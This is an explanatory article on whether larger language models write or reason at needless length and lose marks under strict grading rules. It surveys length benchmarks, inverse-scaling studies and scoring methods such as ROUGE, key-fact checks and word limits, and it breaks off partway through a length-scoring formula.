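# Over-reasoning and verbosity in larger language models, and their effect on scores under strict grading criteria

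## What are over-reasoning and verbosity, and why might they cost marks?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often generate more text than a task needs. Verbosity is excess length in the answer. Over-reasoning, which many papers call overthinking, is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. Both add time and expense. They may also lower scores when a grader applies a rule fixed in advance, and some researchers argue that the largest models lose the most marks this way.

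In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several chatbots to name the largest planet in our solar system. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied only "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, named Jupiter, listed its diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, then named Jupiter again. Everything in the long reply was true. A worse reply, invented here for illustration, would be three paragraphs about the planets, ending "so Jupiter is usually considered the largest, although Saturn is wider if you include its rings".

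If the answer key is the single word "Jupiter", a grader passes the one-word reply. The hedged reply is harder to grade. A program that compares the whole reply with the key finds no match, one that searches for "Jupiter" anywhere accepts it, and one that takes the last planet named records "Saturn" and marks it wrong. Under a ten-word limit, both long replies fail, whether or not they are true. A casual reader with no rule to apply might like DeepSeek's reply best because it taught them something, and might even find the hedge thoughtful.

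This happens in real replies. In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built a test from questions that already contain their own answers. One states that a large pizza has 16 slices and then asks how many slices a large pizza has. Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat correctly added up the slices from all the pizzas in the story and concluded that Albert could eat 48 in a day, which the question hadn't asked.

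### Tokens, parameters and reasoning traces

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a model produces a reply. Software splits the prompt (the text that a user or another program sends) into tokens and gives each one a number. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the most probable, and adds it to the sequence. It repeats this computation for each new token, so a 200-token reply takes 200 rounds. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards.

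Tokens are an inconsistent unit of length. Anthropic notes that its current tokenizer splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its older models' tokenizer did. Two models can therefore write identical replies with different token counts, which is one reason Borisov and colleagues counted characters instead.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, often by rewarding the kinds of reply that people, or models used in their place, rate highly.

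Developers also train some models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Users of its API do not see those tokens but pay for them as output.

A thinking budget is a setting that limits or steers how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's runs from "none" to "max", though few models accept every level. Most of the models in Google's *Gemini thinking* offer low, medium and high. These settings are less precise than the word "budget" suggests. Anthropic's *Effort* describes its version as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A hard cap, by contrast, stops generation once the reasoning trace and the answer together reach a set number of tokens. Both OpenAI and Google warn that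 this can happen before the model has written any visible answer. On a fixed-answer test, the response is then blank and scores nothing, even if the trace contained the right answer.

### Excess in the trace and excess in the answer

The trace and the answer are separate pieces of text, and either can run long without the other. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the relation as a product of two probabilities:

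π(t, y | x) = π(t | x) · π(y | x, t)

Here x is the prompt, t the trace and y the answer. The model generates a trace from the prompt, then an answer from both. So the trace shapes the answer, but the formula doesn't tie the length of y to the length of t. A model can generate ten thousand tokens of reasoning and reply "Jupiter", or skip the reasoning and write an essay.

Commercial products show much the same split. Anthropic reports that on Claude Fable 5.2 the effort setting "barely changes how long the model's replies are", and advises users who want shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt. OpenAI has separate settings for reasoning effort and answer verbosity. The separation is imperfect, since Anthropic also says effort affects every token a model produces, including visible text. Still, the two are separate enough that a study of over-reasoning should not be treated as a study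 of verbosity, or vice versa.

Researchers define excess in an answer in at least two ways. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if it could keep the same meaning with fewer tokens. Borisov and colleagues compare each reply with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient. In the Jupiter case, the Great Red Spot is surplus by the second definition but not by the first, because cutting it loses information. The second definition is more useful for studying marks, because a true fact that the question did not call for can still put an answer over a word limit.

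Some of the extra words that Zhang and colleagues collected look like evasion. One model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied that it was very large, when the answer was 3,029. Another was asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear and listed pig, donkey and rabbit, when the key said bunny costumes. The list more or less includes the right animal, but it leaves the reader to choose.

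Excess in the trace is harder to identify, because a model may have good reason to check its work. *Dynamic Rollout Editing* splits the trace into sentences, extracts a candidate answer after each one, and marks the first sentence at which that candidate is correct. Any over-reasoning comes after that sentence, but the paper does not treat everything after it as waste.

Reasoning that is merely wasteful also differs from reasoning that makes answers worse. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, discusses both as overthinking. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that earlier work mostly treated overthinking as an efficiency problem, and they looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. A model loses no marks under an ordinary answer key if its reasoning is twice as expensive but reaches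 the same answer.

The term "over-reasoning" needs careful reading in older studies. What Chiang and Lee called over-reasoning in 2024 was both excess reasoning and a long answer, because the models they tested had no separate trace and showed their working in the reply. A current reasoning model might do the same needless arithmetic out of sight and then reply "16".

### Three meanings of "bigger"

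People call a model "bigger" when it has more parameters, is a newer release, or reasons for longer. Evidence about one of these changes is not evidence about the others, so the term "larger model" is best kept for a model with more parameters.

Even parameter count can be an ambiguous measure of size. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. One model in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so whether it is larger than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model depends on which number you count. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by total parameters, then repeats the analysis without the mixture-of-experts models. It leaves out models with private weights because nobody outside the companies knows their parameter counts, and this excludes many of the models people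 use.

A newer release may differ from the old one in its data, post-training and default settings, whether or not its size has changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 defaults to high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. Comparing them at their defaults therefore changes both the model and the effort setting, so if Opus 5.5 writes shorter reasoning traces, either change could be the cause.

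Raising the thinking budget, by contrast, does not change a model's parameters. To test whether this distinction matters in practice, Gema and colleagues had reasoning models think for longer on tasks where models with more training were known to do worse. Scores hardly fell, so they concluded that scaling up training and scaling up thinking seem to fail in different ways. To avoid confusing the effects of size and thinking, Saxena and colleagues switched off thinking in every model so that, as far as possible, only size would vary within a family. Models in a family can also differ in training data and design.

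### Inverse scaling

People have good reason to expect larger models to score higher. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* states the usual expectation as "bigger is typically better". Research on scaling laws found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as its parameters, training data and computing power grow, and lower prediction error has generally brought better results on other tasks.

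Inverse scaling means that scores fall as models get larger. Gema and colleagues extend the term to cover scores that fall as any normally helpful resource increases, including the length of reasoning.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes. One winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the typo, but larger ones fail more often because their better grasp of English leads them to correct it. The organisers also hired people to check the answer keys, because a test with a wrong key would show inverse scaling almost automatically, as better models would give more right answers and have them marked wrong.

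In the contest, "larger" meant trained with more computing power, whether through more parameters or more data. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, and only four still showed inverse scaling. As models grew, average scores fell at first and then recovered.

Inverse scaling remains an exception in more recent models. Saxena and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of models that read images as well as text. The largest model in each family usually ranked first or close to first on whole benchmarks. On narrower groups of questions, the smaller model won by a set margin in 375 of 10,434 comparisons.

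Most of this evidence cannot show that large models lose marks by writing too much. For the winning tasks, McKenzie and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to particular answers, so the model wrote no free reply that could have been too long. Saxena and colleagues turned thinking off and mostly asked for the letter of an option. Inverse scaling is a pattern in scores, and verbosity is one of several possible causes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) links verbosity to inverse scaling most directly.

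### Strict criteria and open-ended preference

A strict criterion is a grading rule, fixed in advance, for what earns or loses marks. It might be an answer key, a word limit, or a list of facts that a summary must contain. In much model testing, a person instead picks which of two replies they like better, or the choice is made by an LLM judge, a language model used to grade other models' output.

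Length often helps in that kind of contest. When Chiang and Lee gave GPT-4 pairs of replies to their trivial questions, each with a short correct reply and a long wrong one, it chose the wrong one 34% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model now, and the preference for length was never universal. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the same model favoured shorter summaries when it judged faithfulness and coverage, and Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple things. Still, writing at length can win comparisons and lose marks on a fixed test, so a high preference ranking is weak evidence of how a model will do under an answer key.

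The question is whether models with more parameters produce more unnecessary text than smaller ones, in the trace or in the answer, and whether that text lowers their scores under strict criteria. A lower score for the larger model would show this only if the model wrote more than the task needs and lost marks because of the extra text. The second condition is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues liken verbosity to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. If they are right, a long wrong answer may be long because the model did not have the answer, and cutting it to one word would not make it correct.

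## How is needless length in answers measured, and do larger models produce more of it?

Measuring needless length requires first deciding how long an answer needs to be. Borisov and colleagues decided this in advance for YapBench, their January 2026 benchmark of 304 English prompts that need only a short answer. For each prompt, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, cutting it until removing another token would have spoiled it. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient.

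### Counting characters beyond a sufficient answer

The prompts include 126 that ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 that ask for one line of code or a single command. The other 60 contain almost no information, such as a bare "42", a row of smileys, or "it doesn't work". For these, a few words of acknowledgement or a request to clarify is sufficient.

The excess for one prompt is

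excess = max(0, L − B)

where L is the length of the model's reply in characters and B is the length of the sufficient answer. A reply shorter than the sufficient answer therefore scores zero rather than a negative number. Borisov and colleagues then take the median excess in each of the three categories, so that a handful of enormous replies can't dominate, and average the three medians with equal weight. They call the result the YapIndex.

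One of the paper's examples asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius. The sufficient answer is "0", which is one character. A verbose reply gives the temperature on two scales, specifies standard atmospheric pressure, and warns that impurities can shift the freezing point slightly. It is 147 characters long, so the excess is 146. Elsewhere the paper lists "0°C" as the sufficient answer to nearly the same question. The two-character difference hardly matters against 146, but it shows that people chose these baselines by judgement.

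GPT-3.5-Turbo's median excess was 18 characters on the unclear prompts, 36 on the facts and 14 on the code. The average of the three is 22.7 characters, about four words, which is the lowest of the 76 entries in the ranking, though the model dates from 2023. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 has the highest average, at 1,427 characters. Entries in the middle of the ranking average about 274 characters, or some 45 surplus words on prompts that needed a word or a line.

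Excess length varies a lot between categories, which a single index doesn't show. GPT-5 had the lowest median excess of any model on facts, at 8.5 characters, but its excess on unclear prompts was 272.5. xAI's Grok 4 had an excess of 2 characters on code and 248 on facts. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only "42", its answer included Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and Jackie Robinson's shirt number.

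Borisov and colleagues did not grade the replies for correctness, reasoning that almost any current model can answer these prompts. Extra text can still introduce errors. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. YapBench counts that sentence only as length. It also counts text that some readers would want only as length. Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the world's largest desert and explained that deserts are defined by low rain and snowfall. Someone who expected the Sahara might not believe the answer without that explanation.

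Although a 2023 model ranks first, there is only weak evidence that chatbots have been getting wordier. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the index rises slightly with the date (r = 0.21). Release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and in a sample of 57 a correlation this small could easily be chance. Some developers' models have also become much less wordy. For example, GLM-4.5 scored 1,427, GLM-4.6 scored 931 and GLM-4.7 scored 66, which is fourth place.

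Borisov and colleagues also infer that scale does not inherently cause needless length. They may well be right, but a ranking of models by release date cannot establish this, because newer models do not necessarily have more parameters.

Another way to measure excess is to sort the content of a reply by its purpose. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on five datasets and defined six categories of information in the responses. Besides the minimal answer, the models often included redundant or additional information. If the answer is "Jupiter", for example, repeating it is redundant, and mentioning the Great Red Spot is additional.

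Their main figure is for energy use rather than word count. Prompts that asked for shorter replies, or controlled what information the replies included, cut energy use by 25–60% while preserving quality. This only indirectly measures how much text was unnecessary. Since a model also uses energy to read the prompt, the share of text removed was probably at least as large as the share of energy saved. The figure doesn't show whether the larger models produced more unnecessary text.

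### Answers within one model family

Comparing a large model from one company with a small model from another mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Comparing models of different sizes within a family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

YapBench's full ranking contains a few such pairs with published parameter counts. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model has an index of 558 and the 32-billion-parameter model 725. The larger model wrote more in all three categories, and the gap is well outside the margins of error. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models also has the higher index, 270 for the 120-billion version against 200 for the 20-billion version, but the margins overlap. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion are nearly equal, at 316 and 313.

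A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 264, less than half the figure for the 14-billion one, so a far larger model need not be wordier than smaller ones in the same family. But we can't conclude from this that size makes models terse, because the larger model is a later update with its own training.

The big commercial developers don't publish parameter counts. They do sell models in tiers, and the more expensive tier is presumably the larger model. Tiers are a rough stand-in for size, and the YapIndex gives no consistent ordering of them:

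| Family | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 333 | Sonnet: 285 | Opus: 97 |
| GPT-5 | nano: 175 | mini: 251 | GPT-5: 101 |
| GPT-4.1 | nano: 105 | mini: 76 | GPT-4.1: 168 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite: 476 | Flash: 211 | Pro: 540 |

The top model is the briefest in the first two families and the wordiest in the last two, so a conclusion drawn from a single row would depend on which row was chosen.

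Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared more model sizes in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, which tested 53 models on 14 simple arithmetic tasks, such as sorting a list, adding it up or finding its median. A program generated new problems for each run, up to 42,000 per model, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Models without a separate reasoning trace showed their working in the reply, and the length count includes all of it.

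In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 432 tokens per reply. The average stayed between about 260 and 330 tokens from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. At 72 billion it was 339, which was 30% more than at 32 billion but still less than at 0.5 billion. Accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 21% to 75%. Of Meta's two Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion one gave shorter replies than the 8-billion one, averaging 251 tokens compared with 366, and was far more accurate.

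From these results, Srivastava and colleagues suggest that roughly 14 to 20 billion parameters is the best size for a model, and that excessive scale can encourage verbosity. Their evidence is a score that combines accuracy with brevity. But within Qwen2.5, that score rises with every increase in size, up to 72 billion parameters. The score does fall from 0.727 to 0.668 between Qwen3's 14-billion and 32-billion models. However, the 32-billion model used about a fifth fewer tokens on average, so its lower score is hard to attribute to length.

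*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* ties verbosity to larger models' failures more directly than any other study, yet even it found answers of similar length, with large models averaging 9.1 reasoning steps and small ones 10.5.

### Reasoning traces within one family

YapBench counts only a model's final reply, not its reasoning trace, and a long trace doesn't always lead to a long reply. Given only the character "1", Ai2's Olmo-3.1-32B-Think reasoned for several hundred words about what the user might want, then replied "How can I help you? Ask me anything!"

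The same pattern appears in the ranking, which lists fourteen models both with and without reasoning. For ten of them, the index differs by fewer than 16 characters between the two settings. Among the exceptions, turning reasoning on halved DeepSeek-v3.2's excess and tripled that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus has an index of 281, close to the middle of the ranking, even though it used 6,781 tokens per problem on Srivastava and colleagues' arithmetic problems, more than any other model in their main results.

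So traces need their own comparison. Two studies report the combined length of trace and answer across several sizes of one Qwen family. With reasoning models the trace usually makes up most of that total. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, used 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science, most of them far harder than the arithmetic:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Average tokens | Study |
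|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 50.0% | 3,163 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 70.2% | 3,157 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 81.9% | 3,091 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 82.1% | 3,028 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 86.5% | 3,608 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 84.1% | 2,846 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 21.5% | 116,222 | Du and colleagues |
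| Qwen3.5 | 35 | 46.0% | 43,364 | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 | 53.5% | 23,554 | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 | 67.5% | 26,178 | Du and colleagues |

On easy arithmetic, answer length barely changed across a 53-fold range of model sizes. On the hard problems, it fell steeply as models got larger, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model used more than four times as many tokens as the largest. Du and colleagues call this an "Overthinking Tax", since a small model can generate so many tokens that it loses the advantage of being cheap per token.

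The fourfold figure should be discounted somewhat. Du and colleagues kept only the problems on which token use varied most between models, so their gaps are wider than an ordinary test would show. Much of the 9-billion-parameter model's length also comes from failed attempts. On the mathematics problems, it averaged 200,282 tokens and solved 9%. A trace that long may mean the model never found a way to the answer, rather than that it solved the problem and kept going. Where the provider allowed it, Du and colleagues also set each model to always pick the most probable token, which can trap some reasoning models in loops.

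Size is also hard to compare across the Qwen3.5 series because the three bigger models are mixture-of-experts models. The 35-billion one, for example, uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. To compare such models with ordinary ones, Du and colleagues take the square root of total parameters times active parameters. This gives the 35-billion model an effective size of √(35 × 3), or about 10 billion, barely more than the 9-billion model next to it in the series. Yet the steepest drop in token use in the series, almost two-thirds, happened between these two models.

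The researchers also combine accuracy and length into a single score, on which larger models do well. But they chose the score's settings partly so that larger models would rank above smaller ones in the same family, so it can't support the claim that larger models are more efficient. The raw token counts are better evidence.

Other small models also produce long traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a distilled model, meaning its developers trained it on the output of a much larger one. On mathematics problems in Du and colleagues' study, it averaged 41,415 tokens and solved 14.5%. It may have learned to reason at length from the larger model's output without gaining the ability to make use of that reasoning.

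Some comparisons go against the trend. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens on the arithmetic, while the 3.8-billion Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 3,172 and was only about two points less accurate. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), a report by that model's developers, found that two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and LG's EXAONE, used substantially more thinking tokens than Apriel on all four tests. But the three models come from different companies, and the developers had an incentive to compare their new model with wordier ones, so the result shows little about the effect of size.

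The plain version of Phi-4 has the same 14 billion parameters as Phi-4-reasoning, but its answers averaged 379 tokens, a sixteenth as many, and it scored 79% against Phi-4-reasoning's 72%. Training Phi-4 to reason changed the length of its answers far more than any change of size did in the Qwen3 series.

### The best length falls as models become more capable

If a larger model needs fewer steps than a smaller model to solve a problem, and their traces are equally long, then the larger model's trace contains more unnecessary text.

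In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the number of reasoning steps at which Qwen2.5 models of several sizes are most accurate. For each model, they picked 30 difficult competition problems at random and had it generate 60 solutions to each problem, varying the length as much as possible. Accuracy rose with the number of steps up to a point and then fell. It peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model.

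In their explanation, the final answer depends on every step. They write the probability of reaching it as a product over the steps, where each factor is the probability of posing the right sub-question times the probability of answering it correctly. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to go wrong.

Using more, smaller steps can help a weak model but not a strong one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a weak model gets each step right 70% of the time if it solves a problem in 4 large steps, and 95% of the time if it uses 14 small ones. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.70⁴, or 24%, with large steps and 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, with small ones. A strong model might get each large step right 97% of the time and each small one 99% of the time. It would then solve the problem 89% of the time with large steps and 87% with small ones.

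*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different theory, in which the best number of steps is inversely proportional to how much of the task's structure the model's internal states capture. If a larger model captures twice as much, its best chain has half as many steps.

The measurements on real models are less secure than the theory, partly because they cover only thirty problems. Wu and colleagues also report that the best length beats the longest by as much as 40 percentage points in the 72-billion-parameter model. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the best length after seeing the results, which lets chance inflate the gap. A solution may also be long because the model had already made a mistake, in which case the error caused the length.

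To avoid this problem, they trained small models from scratch on addition problems and controlled the length directly. A sum such as 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 contains six additions, which a model can do one at a time in six steps or three at a time in two. The models differed only in their number of layers, the successive stages of computation each token passes through. At every level of difficulty, models with more layers did best with fewer steps, and harder sums called for more steps for every model. This evidence is much cleaner, but addition is very different from competition mathematics.

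None of this shows what length a model will produce when nobody controls it. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can move it towards the length at which it is most accurate. In one run on addition problems, a model trained on solutions of mixed lengths came to use five steps most often, which was also its most accurate length. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2025) describes this convergence as a compromise between too little reasoning, which leaves the problem half-solved, and too much, which resembles a statistical model overfitting its data.

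Training can also make the reasoning traces of large and small models artificially similar in length. Wu and colleagues point out that developers often train models of several sizes on the same reasoning examples, or train small models on a large one's traces. That might be why Qwen3's traces are so similar in length from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. If so, and if the best length also falls with size in that family, the larger Qwen3 models over-reason more than the smaller ones even though they write no more. Counting tokens alone cannot detect this, and nobody has yet tested it directly. It is probably the strongest form of the claim that larger models over-reason.

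### Token counts for the leading models

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* gives the average number of output tokens that each model generates per task in the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests for ranking models. These figures are useful to anyone paying for the models, but much less useful for finding out whether larger models write more, because the sizes of the most widely used models are secret.

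It can be unclear which model produced the tokens being counted. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, it used Anthropic's default arrangement, which passes requests that trigger a safety flag to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. Those models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This probably has little effect on the average, but the count covers several models, each of unknown size.

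A bigger problem is the effort setting. Du and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at five levels on the same 200 problems:

| Effort | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.0% | 260 |
| low | 75.0% | 1,603 |
| medium | 86.0% | 4,692 |
| high | 88.5% | 10,018 |
| extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 |

The highest setting used 51 times as many tokens as the lowest, a far larger gap than any between model sizes in the Qwen families. Most of the extra tokens at the lower end were useful, since accuracy nearly tripled between "none" and "low". Going from "medium" to "extra high" added 8,600 tokens, almost tripling the length, and raised accuracy by four points. Whether those tokens count as excess depends on how much that gain matters.

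New releases can reverse a comparison between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 16,201. Opus 4.7 then averaged 7,481, less than half of Sonnet's figure, with almost the same accuracy as Opus 4.6. As with any new release, the cause may be something other than size.

The gaps between companies are wider still. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting solved 82.5% of the problems and GPT-5.4 at medium solved 82.0%, but the DeepSeek model used 26 times as many tokens. Differences in how the companies split text into tokens can't explain that gap, because the counts differed by at most 10% when Du and colleagues ran several tokenizers over the same output.

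Some individual counts look doubtful. GPT-5.4 averaged 4,646 tokens on the mathematics problems at low effort and only 659 at high effort, the reverse of what the setting is meant to do. A twenty-sixfold gap can remain despite a few errors of that kind, but a gap of 10% or 20% between two models may be due to such errors alone.

Among models whose size is public, parameter count has so far been a poor guide to answer length. Larger models sometimes write longer answers than smaller models in the same family, and sometimes shorter ones. In the clearest series of reasoning traces on hard problems, traces get shorter as models grow, mostly because the smallest model struggles and writes long ones. Length varies much more with whether the developer trained the model to reason, which version it is, and how much effort the user asked for. If larger models do lose marks through their length, it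 is more likely because they need fewer words than they use, or because the extra words do more damage, than because they write more than small models do.

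## How do grading rules turn extra words into lost marks?

An unnecessary sentence can lower a score, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the grading rule. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet but added a false statement about Pluto. Its reply would pass a check for the answer "Mercury" but fail a rule that allows no false statements.

### Overlap with a reference text

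One old way to grade a summary is to compare its words with those of a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary. Padding lowers precision and omissions lower recall. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

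This average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't make up for very poor precision with excellent recall.

ROUGE, a family of scores from 2004, applies these measures to text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is 20 words long, and two models summarise the same article:

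| Summary length | Words shared with the reference | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 words | 14 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The longer summary captures more of the reference but scores lower. It would have to share 18 of the 20 reference words to tie. If the researchers had reported recall alone, it would have scored higher. The R in ROUGE stands for "recall-oriented", but not every version reports recall alone, so what a ROUGE score shows about length depends on which version the paper uses.

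Scoring by word overlap also penalises paraphrases as if they were padding. A summary that says "judges overturned the decision" gets almost no credit against a reference that says "the court reversed its ruling". *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human judgements of the factual accuracy of 2,246 news summaries. For individual summaries, the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.38 for the three ROUGE scores, compared with 0.83 for the paper's own GPT-4-based method. The test is slightly unfair to ROUGE, which was not designed to detect factual errors. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 also did much better at ranking whole summarisation systems, with correlations of about 0.9.

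### Key facts

FineSurE replaces shared words with key facts. A key fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information and mentions at most two or three entities. People write the list of key facts where possible, and otherwise a language model extracts it. An LLM judge then does two jobs. It checks each sentence of the summary for factual errors, and it matches each key fact to the sentences that convey it. This gives three scores:

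- faithfulness = sentences with no factual error / all sentences in the summary
- completeness = key facts that the summary conveys / all key facts on the list
- conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact / all sentences in the summary

In FineSurE's example, a three-sentence summary is checked against a list of four key facts. Only one sentence is free of errors, so the summary scores 33% for faithfulness. It includes three of the key facts, so it scores 75% for completeness. Two of its sentences convey at least one key fact, so it scores 67% for conciseness. Because FineSurE measures faithfulness by the sentence, a long sentence with one wrong date counts as wholly wrong. Some other studies count separate claims, which is more forgiving.

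Suppose a source has five key facts. Summary A covers four of them in three sentences, all relevant. Summary B covers all five in six sentences, of which four are relevant.

| | Completeness | Conciseness | Equal weights | Completeness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 80% | 100% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Summary B | 100% | 67% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

The short summary wins with equal weights, and the long one wins when completeness counts double. They tie when completeness carries 62.5% of the weight. Neither weighting is more correct in general. A doctor reading a patient's history might accept two useless sentences to get the fifth fact, while someone skimming headlines would not. If a study reports one combined score, its finding about length may depend on the weights chosen.

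The conciseness formula also misses some kinds of verbosity. It counts sentences, so a model can improve its score by packing the same words into fewer, longer sentences. It doesn't penalise repetition, because a sentence that restates a key fact still counts as conveying one. If Summary B repeated one of its key facts in a seventh sentence, its conciseness would rise from 67% to 71%.

The score also depends on someone's judgement of which facts matter. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had people apply the same three measures to 2,025 summaries. Annotators largely agreed about which facts belonged on the list (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about which sentences conveyed those facts, scoring 0.80 for short lifestyle articles and 0.41 for medical papers on a stricter scale. Lee and colleagues also found that automatic graders had more trouble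 identifying unnecessary sentences than checking faithfulness or completeness. A small difference in conciseness scores is therefore weak evidence that one model is more concise than another, especially on long technical texts.

### When one error fails the whole answer

Some graders give no partial credit and fail any answer that contains an error. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all n claims are right is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten claims and 36% for twenty. These graders would therefore pass the shorter answer far more often, though a grader who records the share of correct claims would give both answers 95% on average.

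Assuming that errors are independent makes this too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster, because an answer about the wrong person will have the wrong birthplace, dates and career together. This clustering leaves more of the long answers with no errors.

Accuracy may fall as answers get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct facts in model-written biographies was 94.5% when the prompt asked for 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of other subjects, the share fell only from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

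These declines are small, but an all-or-nothing grading rule magnifies them. If biographies made one claim for every ten words and errors were independent, a 100-word biography would be free of errors 57% of the time, and a 500-word one less than 1% of the time. Most of that drop comes from the larger number of claims, because even if accuracy had stayed at 94.5%, the long biography would be free of errors only 6% of the time.

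Some current tests use rules this strict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which each question gives a laboratory problem and four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so adding one doubtful statement to be safe can lose the mark. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses two medical benchmarks with all-or-nothing scoring. In PhysicianBench, a model must pass every checkpoint in a case, and in CHI-Bench it must pass both a workflow check and a check against a rubric (a list of grading criteria).

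An all-or-nothing rule doesn't always favour the shorter answer, though, because a brief answer may leave out something a checkpoint requires. Extra text loses marks under these rules only when the grader checks the additional claims and some of them are wrong.

### Word limits

A word limit is the only one of these rules that penalises length itself.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models keep to a requested length. It paired each of 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). Separate prompts asked for exactly, at most or at least each length, which made 10,800 prompts. The test measures only length, so a worthless answer of the right length gets full marks.

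For exact lengths, they first calculate the proportional deviation, d = (actual length − requested length) / requested length. The score is then

- 100 × e^(−2d) if the answer is too long or exactly right
- 100 × e^(5d) if it is too short, which makes d negative

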